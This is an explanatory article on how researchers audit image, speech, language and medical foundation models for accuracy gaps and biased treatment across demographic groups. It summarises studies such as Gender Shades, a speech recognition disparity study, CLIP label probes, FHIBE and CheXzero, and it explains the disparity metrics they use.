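# Auditing large vision, speech and language models for bias and performance gaps across groups

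## What these audits measure and how they began

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once, on broad data, and that other people then adapt to many different tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, choosing "foundation" because such a model is incomplete until somebody builds on it. An audit is a systematic test of a model against a stated question. Here, the question is whether the model works or behaves differently across groups of people who share an attribute such as gender, race, age, skin tone, accent or first language. Some writers use "audit" more narrowly. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, counts a test as an audit only if someone other than the system's maker conducts it, which would rule out OpenAI's early study of its own model CLIP.

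Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, a model that relates images to text, on 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper, which turns speech in nearly a hundred languages into text, on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Large language models, of which OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example, learn to predict the next word of a text and can then attempt tasks a user describes in plain language.

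### Auditing something unfinished

The auditor of a dictation app knows what the app is for and roughly who uses it, so she can record some of those users and compare the transcripts with what they said. But a foundation model has, as Bommasani and colleagues put it, "no specified purpose" before somebody adapts it. The same copy of CLIP might sort holiday photographs, where a mislabelled face is a nuisance, or search security camera footage, where it could lead to an arrest. The auditor therefore has to choose a task and a population, and strictly speaking the finding holds only for those choices.

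Developers also change the model before anyone uses it, by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples) or compressing it to save money. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) compressed a speech system built around Whisper by removing layers from the part that processes sound. Removing the top two of 32 layers lowered the overall word error rate slightly, from 21.6% to 21.1%, but raised it for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. Neither an audit of the original model nor the compressed model's overall error rate would have revealed this increase.

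Providers also change models after release. Facchini asked language models to decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after the September 2025 round, the providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the access route the study used. The fourth was still on sale under the same name, but it favoured graduates of elite universities about a fifth less strongly than before.

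The case for auditing the base model anyway is that a great many applications may be built on it and inherit its biases. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish intrinsic bias, which an auditor can measure in the foundation model itself, from extrinsic harm, which people suffer through a particular application. How much of the model's bias carries over into applications is far from settled, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the source and impact of such biases as poorly understood.

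### Accuracy, and treatment or portrayal

Audits measure unequal accuracy and unequal treatment or portrayal. A speech recogniser that garbles one dialect more than another is unequally accurate, and an auditor can show this by comparing its output with a correct transcript. Unequal treatment or portrayal often has no correct answer to check against. Nobody knows the right sum to invest in a start-up, but the sum should not change when only the founder's name does. Similarly, there is no single right picture of a nurse, but a model that draws a woman every time is repeating a stereotype. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of translation systems that default to male pronouns and so misgender people.

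A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it might recognise faces equally well in every group but still link some groups' faces to words about crime more than others'.

### The arithmetic of disparity

Suppose a model gets $m_g$ of the $n_g$ test items from group $g$ wrong. The group's error rate is $e_g = m_g / n_g$, and auditors mostly summarise the differences between groups with these quantities:

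$$\text{gap} = \max_g e_g - \min_g e_g \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{\max_g e_g}{\min_g e_g} \qquad \text{worst-group error} = \max_g e_g$$

The gap and the ratio between two groups' error rates can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. If system A errs on 2% of one group and 6% of another, while system B errs on 20% and 30%, then A has a gap of 4 points and a ratio of 3, and B has a gap of 10 points and a ratio of 1.5. A is more equal by the gap, but B is more equal by the ratio, even though B is worse for both groups. The ratio also depends on whether one counts errors or successes, because A's accuracies of 98% and 94% differ by a factor of only 1.04.

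In real systems, the gap between groups can grow while the ratio falls. When Kolluri and colleagues removed eight layers from their speech system, its error rate rose from 13.7% to 26.5% for Asian speakers and from 27.2% to 51.0% for Black speakers. The gap grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, but the ratio fell from 1.99 to 1.92. They used the worst group's error as their main measure and reported the gap and ratio beside it, which seems sensible. A gap can also narrow while the system gets worse. In the same experiment, the gap between age groups narrowed only because errors increased less for the oldest speakers, who had the highest error rate to begin with, than for the other groups.

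Speech has its own error rate, the word error rate or WER:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the machine substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words the person spoke. If someone says "please send the form by Friday" and the transcript reads "please send a form Friday", there is one substitution and one deletion in six words, a WER of 0.33. The formula counts every mismatch equally, including harmless differences in spelling or format. Radford and colleagues found in their work on Whisper that standardising the text before scoring cut the WER on several datasets by up to half. A group whose speech contains more words with several accepted spellings could therefore look worse served than it is.

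When the output is a decision, auditors often compare how frequently each group gets the favourable outcome. Demographic parity holds when those frequencies are equal:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = b)$$

where $\hat{Y} = 1$ stands for the favourable decision and $A$ for the person's group. (The four-fifths rule in US employment practice is a test on the ratio of such rates.) The definition makes no mention of a correct decision, so it can conflict with accuracy. Imagine that 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men who apply for a job are qualified, and that a model selects exactly those people. Its error rate is zero for both groups, and it misses demographic parity by 30 points. Whether that is a fault depends largely on how far one trusts the label "qualified".

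### Gender Shades

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already compared how well software guessed the gender of women's and men's faces. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) also compared results by skin type. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of the canonical studies that opened the way for algorithmic auditing as a field.

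Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled photographs of faces "male" or "female". They first found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two existing test sets had lighter skin, so good average accuracy on either set was weak evidence of accuracy on people with darker skin. They therefore collected 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen for their contrast in skin tone and the high share of women in their parliaments. A dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point medical scale. The study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

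| Error rate (%) | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits but at least 61% of each service's errors. Splitting the results by gender alone or skin type alone would not have shown how high their error rates were, which is the argument for testing intersectional groups, people who share two or more attributes. Later authors tend to quote error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but these come from two different companies' products. The widest gap within one product was IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points. The ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates is undefined for Microsoft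 because its lowest rate was zero.

Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates are usually read as the share of each group that the service misclassified. The Microsoft and IBM results fit this reading, because the four group rates, weighted by group size, average out to the overall error. However, the paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of faces labelled female that belonged to men, and the results are inconsistent with that.

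Photo quality might have affected the results, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore reran the analysis on only the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people from both skin groups. In that subset, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The study did not establish why. The companies had not described their training data, and Buolamwini and Gebru allow that darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in that data. Another weakness is that the reference labels were based on names, titles and appearance, not supplied by the parliamentarians themselves.

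### Five speech services

Two years later, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues applied much the same method to speech in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). They cut recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched them across the two groups by length and by the speaker's age and gender. That left 2,141 snippets from each group, 19.8 hours in all. They ran every snippet through speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and compared the output with human transcripts, after standardising spellings and removing filler words from both.

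The average word error rate (WER) was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, a ratio of 1.8. Black men had the highest average, at 0.41. Even Microsoft's service, which performed best overall, had rates of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers. The averages arguably understate the difference. If a transcript with a WER above 0.5 is useless, then 23% of Black speakers' snippets had useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of white speakers', a ratio of about 14.

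Koenecke and colleagues also found evidence that the higher error rates for Black speakers came from how the services process the sound of speech. Unfamiliar words did not explain the gap, because the services' vocabularies included 98 to 99% of the words that either group spoke. Word order apparently didn't explain it either, because three public language models of the kind such services probably contain predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better than the white speakers'. The researchers then compared 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words. Error rates were still roughly twice as high for the Black speakers. The researchers thought the likely cause of the problem was a shortage of recordings of Black speakers in the training data.

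The study's Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and its white speakers in California, so the effects of race and region are hard to separate. The researchers answer that errors rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a snippet. They also note that speakers in Rochester, New York, who used few of these features, had a median error of 0.20, close to the 0.18 of white speakers in Sacramento. This is a fair but incomplete answer, because the site with the highest errors, Princeville in North Carolina, also supplied the oldest recordings, which came from cassette tapes made in 2004.

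### From products to a foundation model

Both of these audits tested finished services with a single job. CLIP has no fixed job and no fixed list of answers. It converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and does the same with any phrase a user types. To classify a photograph, the user writes some labels and CLIP measures how similar each label's embedding is to the image's. In the form that Birhane and colleagues give, a label with similarity $c_j$ then receives the score

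$$p_j = \frac{\exp(100\,c_j)}{\sum_k \exp(100\,c_k)}$$

The scores add up to 1. A label whose similarity is 0.02 higher than that of another label gets about seven times the score, and some label has to come first even if they all fit badly.

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), by a team mostly from OpenAI, audited CLIP on 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a public collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. The team added "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person" to FairFace's own categories. CLIP gave one of the non-human labels to about 14% of the images of Black people, compared with less than 8% for every other racial group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the images of men and 9.8% of the images of women. People under 20 received a large share of both kinds of label. When the team added the label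 "child", CLIP gave non-human or crime-related labels to far fewer of the young faces.

Only a word in the user's list had changed, not the model, so the error rates depend on both CLIP and the list. Gender Shades could report an error rate for IBM's product as it stood that spring, but any error rate reported for CLIP has to be accompanied by what the user typed. In a second test, on portraits of members of the US Congress, Agarwal and colleagues varied the minimum score a label needed to be counted. With a low threshold, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The threshold a product designer chooses therefore also affects which labels the model gives people.

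The OpenAI team described its probes as preliminary, and it used labels that a decent product would not offer, though any user could type them. Birhane and colleagues later reran the label test on openly available CLIP-type models. They used 597 studio portraits of people who had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender, and they included "human being" as a label, which the OpenAI team had not.

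### What each kind of evidence can show

Later audits have spread out from these beginnings into several designs, and they answer different questions.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test by group | Runs examples with known answers from each group | The model fails one group more often on this task | The cause, and other tasks |
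| Paired-input experiment | Sends inputs identical except for a group cue, such as a name or an accent | The cue itself changes the output | How much the effect matters among real, messier inputs |
| Audit of free-form output | Collects many answers or images and codes how they portray people | Stereotypes and omissions where no right answer exists | Whether other coders would agree, and the effect on readers |
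| Audit of associations and training data | Compares embeddings (an association score) or counts who appears in the data, and how | Where an unequal pattern may come from | Whether it reaches any product |
| Observation in use | Records what happens to people who meet a deployed system | Actual consequences | Which part of the system produced them |

The identical-phrase test by Koenecke and colleagues falls between the first two rows because its speakers said the same words but differed in more than race.

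The choice between audit designs is largely a trade-off between control and realism. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an auditor can hardly separate bias from topic, syntax or context in real-world text, while artificial tests may pick up surface preferences that never affect a real task. Under any design, a model can satisfy the chosen fairness measure and still do substantial harm that the measure does not capture, as *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) warns. That paper, which presents a tool for estimating fairness measures with few queries, suggests pairing the numbers with accounts from the people affected.

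## Accuracy by group in general image models

To compare a model's accuracy across groups, an auditor needs photographs, a question with a right answer about each one, and reliable information about the people or places shown. The question might be which object is in the picture, where a person is standing, or whether two portraits show the same face.

Suitable photographs are hard to find. For Gender Shades, other people had to judge the politicians' gender and skin type, and many later test sets use pictures that researchers copied from the web without asking permission. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) looked at 27 image sets used in fairness tests. Seven had been withdrawn by their creators, and only a handful mentioned consent.

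### FHIBE and what it cost

Xiang and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, built a replacement called FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark. It holds 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas, all of whom agreed to this use and can withdraw at any time. The people photographed reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone, and details such as hairstyle and pose. Paid annotators outlined each body and marked up to 33 points on it, such as an elbow or an ear. About 45% of the photographs come from Africa and 4% from Europe.

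Collecting 28,703 candidate images cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, and quality checks, legal work and a data platform added around $450,000. The team kept just over a third of the images, so each published photograph cost about $74, excluding pay for the 25 researchers, engineers and managers involved. GeoDE, a set of object photographs from around the world, cost $1.08 an image, also excluding researchers' time.

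Paying FHIBE's contributors fairly seems to have attracted fraud. The team removed 3,848 images because the sender might not have been the person pictured, and the removed images showed older and lighter-skinned people more often than the rest. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each, so results for the smallest groups are uncertain.

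### CLIP and BLIP-2 on FHIBE

When Xiang and colleagues had CLIP choose among 16 gender-related descriptions, it chose a gender-neutral one for 69% of images of people who use "he" and 38% of images of people who use "she". They take this as a sign that CLIP treats men as the default. Because a neutral label is not wrong for anyone, this is more a difference in treatment than in accuracy. CLIP's gender errors were rarest for stereotypical combinations of pronoun and hairstyle, such as "he" with short hair, and common for people who use "he" and have long hair.

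The researchers also tested whether CLIP could classify each scene as indoor or outdoor. When they blacked out the person, accuracy rose on the indoor pictures and fell on the outdoor ones. Seeing a person had apparently made CLIP more likely to predict "outdoors", and the effect was strongest for people of African ancestry. The background stayed the same, which makes this good evidence that the person affected the prediction. CLIP also predicted rural scenes more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, but that is harder to interpret because some groups may really have submitted more pictures from the countryside.

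BLIP-2, a 2023 model that answers questions about images, got pronouns wrong five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". When asked why someone was likeable, it often gave the person's gender as the reason. When asked about someone's occupation, it sometimes answered "teacher" and sometimes "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief". Researchers also asked it what crime the person had committed, which a photograph can't show. BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he". The absolute rates depend heavily on the researchers' methods, because they chose the question wordings that drew the most answers and identified toxic answers with a list of keywords. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the model was asked the same questions about every group.

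### Why FHIBE and FACET disagreed

FHIBE's main use is in testing narrower models, such as those that find people or faces in a picture. For each attribute, Xiang and colleagues compared the median scores of the worst and best groups:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{median score of worst group}}{\text{median score of best group}}$$

A value of 0 means no disparity. The analysis included only groups with at least ten people and differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The largest disparities were between intersectional groups. Older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often among the groups with the worst results, but the pattern varied by model. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with skin type II, while MTCNN, another detector, did best on women of the same ancestry and skin type.

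The direction of a gap can also depend on the test set. FACET is an older set of about 32,000 licensed photographs showing 50,000 people, and annotators judged each person's skin tone by eye. Models that detect people were more accurate for lighter skin on FACET but for darker skin on FHIBE.

To find out why, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each detector's score on a photograph from everything they knew about it. Useful predictors included body pose (lying down, for example), contact such as hugging, the shape of the image, and how many of the marked body points were visible, which indicates how much of the body is hidden. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, did better when more points were visible, and among photographs with many visible points its accuracy no longer differed significantly by skin tone.

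Most of the skin-tone gap probably came from how people were posed and how much of them was hidden, which can easily differ between two collections of photographs. This explanation is fairly convincing for FHIBE, although a smaller subset also makes any real difference harder to detect. It is more of an inference for FACET, because the analysis relies on annotations that most other sets lack.

The same approach explained several other gaps. RetinaFace detected men's faces less reliably, partly because more men were bald. Models that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more from picture to picture. These gaps still affect people, but a developer could address the second gap by making the model robust to changes in hairstyle, without collecting more photographs of women.

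### Photographs by blind and low-vision users

Software that describes what a phone's camera sees could greatly help people who are blind or have low vision, but their photographs differ from other people's. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 variants of CLIP on ORBIT and VizWiz-Classification, two sets of images that such users had taken with assistive apps, and on two sets of web images. In each test, CLIP had to match a photograph to one name from a fixed list of objects.

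Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on average for the blind and low-vision users' images, with a gap of 6.7 points for the best variant and 22.8 for the worst. Each image set has its own list of objects, so part of the gap may arise because the list for these users' images is harder to choose from. Comparisons within a single set are therefore more informative about causes.

One cause was the type of object photographed. When the object appeared alone, CLIP recognised it in 58.9% of ORBIT images of everyday objects, such as keys, but in 41.8% of images of objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille devices. In cluttered scenes, the figures were 50.9% and 25.8%. Captions in three large training sets mention the assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than the everyday ones, after adjustment for the number of synonyms counted.

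Image quality was another cause. Massiceti and colleagues estimated its effect with a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_1 + \beta_1 X + \alpha_2 D + \beta_2 D X$$

Here $p$ is the probability that CLIP names the object correctly, $X$ records whether the image has a given flaw, and $D$ records whether the object is assistive, meaning that only blind or low-vision people use it. The term $\beta_2$ shows whether a flaw lowers accuracy more for assistive objects than for others. On ORBIT, bad lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points, blur by 11, and an awkward viewpoint or a partly hidden object by 9 each. On VizWiz, hidden objects caused the largest drop, 14 points, while blur lowered accuracy by only 1. Most flaws did not lower accuracy more for assistive objects, but accuracy on these objects was already 29 points lower.

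The wording of labels also affected CLIP's accuracy. It was 7.1 points lower when the label gave an object's material ("plastic cup") than when it gave its colour ("yellow mug"), and blind users commonly describe things by touch.

The researchers also tried giving CLIP five example photographs of each object. This cut the gap between everyday and assistive objects from 17.1 points to 2.1 when the object was alone. In cluttered scenes, which are closer to real use, the gap fell only from 25.1 points to 14.6, and more examples hardly helped.

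### Harmful labels in Casual Conversations

OpenAI's finding that CLIP gave non-human labels to Black faces prompted a larger test at Meta. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used Casual Conversations, two collections with more than 70,000 videos of about 8,500 people, who had stated their own age and gender. Annotators had judged their skin tone. The researchers cropped a face from each video and had several models choose among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, plus "people" and "face". They marked 20 categories as harmful: 18 kinds of monkey or ape, "pig" and "cockroach". They counted a prediction as harmful if these categories made up most of the model's top five labels.

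Averaged over the models, 72.9% of predictions were harmful for the darkest skin type and 21.6% for lighter skin, a ratio of 3.4, although the paper describes it as nearly 4. For BLIP-2, the rates were 44.5% and 6.7%, a ratio of 6.6. Nearly 4.4% of the people received harmful predictions in every video of them, so a single bad frame cannot explain those predictions.

The very high rates are partly due to the scoring rule. Only two labels were plainly human, so a model could rank "people" and "face" first and second and still fail if the next three labels were monkeys. But the list was the same for all groups, so the rule alone doesn't explain why the results were so much worse for darker-skinned people.

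Differences by gender and age were inconsistent across models. One CLIP model made harmful predictions for 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, whereas BLIP-2 did so for 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. The age trends were also opposite in the two model families.

Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that progress on standard tests has not reduced the disparity by skin tone, since BLIP-2 scores higher than CLIP on those tests but has a higher ratio. That conclusion depends on measuring the disparity as a ratio, because BLIP-2's gap of 37.8 points is smaller than the 51.3-point gap in the averages, and its rates are lower at both ends of the skin-tone scale. Larger CLIP models did not make harmful predictions consistently more or less often than smaller ones, but they assigned higher confidence to the ones they made.

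### Household objects by income and region

Accuracy can also vary with where a photograph comes from, even when nobody is in it. Dollar Street contains photographs of household items from homes at very different income levels. A stove or toothbrush can look quite different in a poor home and a rich one. GeoDE covers everyday objects from several world regions.

*DINOv3* (2025), Meta's report on the image model of the same name, reports accuracy by income and region for that model and two earlier ones. The gaps and ratios below are calculated from those accuracies.

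| Model | Low income (%) | High income (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio | Africa (%) | Europe (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 3.4 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 3.3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 | 2.5 |

Accuracy has risen for every group, and both gaps have narrowed. But the newest model still makes over three times as many errors on low-income images as on high-income ones, a slightly higher ratio than SEERv2's.

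Google's vision–language model SigLIP 2 narrowed the gap between groups even less. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the large version raised accuracy on Dollar Street from 52.1% to 55.2% but narrowed the gap between income levels only from 32.0 to 31.1 points. Across all sizes of the new model, the gap stayed between 28 and 33 points. The developers had filtered the training data to weaken links between objects and gender, and the large version's score on that measure fell from 35.5% to 7.3%, a much larger improvement than for income. On GeoDE, where overall accuracy was already about 94%, they found little or no reduction in the differences between regions.

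Across several model families, *STAMP* (2026) found that better models improved more on photographs from high-income homes than on those from low-income homes. The opposite happened between DINOv2 and DINOv3, where accuracy rose by 2.2 points on low-income images and by 0.4 points on high-income images, which had less room to improve.

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) reports that each region has roughly the same number of samples in both Dollar Street and GeoDE and that image quality is consistent across regions, which suggests that poor cameras do not explain the accuracy gap. The labels are a more serious concern. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabelled Dollar Street by what each object is for, because the original labels often put culturally specific objects in generic categories and were sometimes wrong. A model can fail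 to match such a label even when it has identified the object correctly, so some of the measured gap may come from the labels.

### Vision–language models tested in 2026

Models that take images and answer in text can attempt all these tasks without special training. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three much smaller open models (Gemma 3n, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Phi-4 Multimodal) on 120 images per group.

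On the newer Casual Conversations set, the models had to place each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, and an answer one step off counted as right. Qwen answered "type 3" for 99.8% of the faces, so it scored 100% on types 2, 3 and 4 and 0% on types 1, 5 and 6. These scores reflect Qwen's default answer and are weak evidence of how well it recognizes darker or lighter skin. Gemini's answers varied much more, and its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for the lightest type to 100% for type 3.

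A model can also look fair because it gives the same answer to most inputs. When the models named what a person in a video was doing, their accuracy differed very little by age, gender or skin tone, but their answer was "standing" for about 66% to 88% of the clips. The test also had only 20 clips per group, too few to detect moderate differences.

Judging whether two photographs show the same person is a better test, because no default answer is automatically correct for one group. Gemini was right on 94.5% of pairs for both Black women and white men, but on 80.1% for Asian women, an error rate 3.6 times as high. Gemma and Phi-4 were least accurate on Indian women, at 64.2% and 55.0% respectively.

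*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on the same task and generally found larger differences by ethnicity than by gender. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a model is as likely to accept photos of two different people as a match as it is to reject two photos of the same person. On a set of faces called IJB-C, all eight models did worst on the African group. FaceLLM-8B had an equal error rate of 35.3% for that group and 21.2% for the Asian group. On another face set, the same model had the best overall accuracy of the eight but also the largest disparity between groups. IJB-C is an awkward choice because it has been discontinued, which is why Xiang and colleagues left it out of their own comparison.

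Accuracy at recognising places also varies by region. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested how well six models could work out their location from street-level views of 1,200 places. All six made larger distance errors in developing countries, where GPT-5 Mini's average error was 792 km larger than in developed ones. But the models did not name the right city or country significantly more often in developed countries. A few very large errors can raise the average distance without much changing the share of correct answers, and in Melanesia and Polynesia the models' average error was more than 10,000 km.

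### Whether larger models close the gaps

Larger models tend to be more accurate for everyone, which often narrows accuracy gaps somewhat without closing them. In the tests on blind and low-vision users' images, the larger CLIP models had a smaller accuracy gap between those images and web images, but none closed it. The gap in accuracy between everyday and assistive objects stayed about the same however much data the model had trained on.

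*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the broadest test of the effect of model size, covering 194 public models. The correlation between a model's scale and its performance was 0.68 on ImageNet. It fell to 0.48 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces used to test for a single misleading cue, and to 0.05 on UrbanCars, which combines several such cues. UrbanCars is about vehicles, not people, so its figure is only indirect evidence about demographic groups. On stereotypes, *Melange* (2026) found that larger models were fairer in the Qwen2.5-VL family but found no clear trend in the InternVL3.5 family.

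Sarridis and colleagues found that the size and quality of the training data had a more consistent relationship with accuracy for the worst-off group. But it matters how developers define quality. They often use CLIP to discard web images that match their captions poorly. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared models trained with and without this filter. In the configuration with the lowest unfiltered error, filtering reduced the average error on Western-centred classification tests from 20.4% to 19.5%, but raised the error on Dollar Street from 61.0% to 67.1%.

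## Accuracy by group in medical image models

Auditors can test accuracy more strictly on medical images than on photos of faces or household objects. Each scan comes with a diagnosis to check the model against, the patient's record usually gives age and sex and sometimes race, and doctors can be asked to read the same images. The harm from errors is also clear, because a patient wrongly classified as healthy may go without treatment.

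Medical image collections have gaps in both the patients they cover and the details they record. The largest one listed in *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) holds 26.5 million eye images from the UK and records only the patients' age. The researchers found no large collections from Africa. Among the public chest X-ray sets that auditors use most, only MIMIC-CXR (MIMIC) from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford record race. Diagnosis labels are also often second-hand. Software extracted MIMIC's labels from radiologists' written reports, so a label can be wrong even when the report was right.

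### Underdiagnosis and AUROC

The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom a model calls healthy. For group $g$, with $FN_g$ ill patients missed and $TP_g$ ill patients detected, it is

$$\text{UDR}_g = \frac{FN_g}{FN_g + TP_g}$$

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that chest X-ray models more often underdiagnosed patients who were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes.

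Most models output a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as disease. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

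Two groups can have the same AUROC and very different underdiagnosis rates. Suppose a model gives two ill patients in one group scores of 0.6 and 0.8 and two healthy patients 0.3 and 0.5, and every score in the other group is 0.3 lower. The AUROC is 1 in both groups, because every ill patient scores higher than every healthy patient in the same group. But with a threshold of 0.55 for everyone, the model detects both ill patients in the first group and misses both in the second.

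### CheXzero and the radiologists

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero on about 859,000 images from five collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. CheXzero is based on CLIP, and its developers trained it on MIMIC's X-rays and reports without disease labels. It classifies images using sentences as labels, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

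Three board-certified radiologists had also read 666 of the CheXpert images. CheXzero was about as accurate as they were or better, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94 for three conditions. But its underdiagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, especially between white men and Black women.

The paper reports p-values as small as $10^{-206}$ for these differences, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The test probably compared 1,000 random resamples of the same images, and drawing more resamples makes such a p-value smaller. About 5% of all CheXpert images show Black patients. If the 666 images had the same mix, only about 36 showed Black patients, and even fewer showed Black women with a given disease.

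The larger collections provide better evidence. On MIMIC, CheXzero wrongly gave the label "no finding" more often to women, to patients aged 18 to 40 and to Black patients, and more often still to Black women. Among women, the rate was around 20 percentage points higher at ages 18 to 40 than above 80. On the Spanish collection, PadChest, the researchers examined 48 findings that CheXzero detected reasonably well. Underdiagnosis differed by more than 5 points between women and men for 31 of them, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. The most extreme figures come from few images, with 102 for a 24-point sex gap in multiple nodules and 163 for a 100-point age gap in tracheostomy tubes.

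These are all diagnostic errors, made by the model and the radiologists working separately, so they don't show what happens to patients once a doctor uses the model. The doctor might catch a disease the model missed, or might trust the model and miss it too. A wrong "no finding" probably does more harm if the hospital uses the model to decide whose scan can wait than if a radiologist reads every scan.

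### Sex, age and race in the embeddings

Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict patients' sex, age and race from CheXzero's embeddings of 480 MIMIC X-rays, balanced by those attributes. The AUROC was 0.92 for identifying female patients, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for Black women. Three radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. The comparison favours the model somewhat, because its classifier learned from labelled examples while the radiologists had no practice at the task.

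There is some evidence that medical image models use demographics as a shortcut to a diagnosis, although an embedding can contain a patient's race without the diagnosis depending on it. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the chest X-ray models that predicted demographics most accurately also tended to have the largest gaps between groups. Models do seem to use other shortcuts. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse on images without a chest drain. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on them works best on patients who have already been diagnosed.

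### Missed blood clots in younger patients

*A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* (2026) found its widest age gaps in detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. It tested three models, MedImageInsight, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP, on INSPECT, a collection that pairs CT scans of the lung arteries with health records. Underdiagnosis rates were 0.63 to 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.31 to 0.41 for those aged 75 to 90. The age gap was larger than the gaps by race or gender, and it persisted in seven further tasks about patients' later outcomes. None of the models was a strong detector, with overall AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.684, compared with 0.721 for a baseline model. A companion paper, *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities*, reports that adding the health records barely helped.

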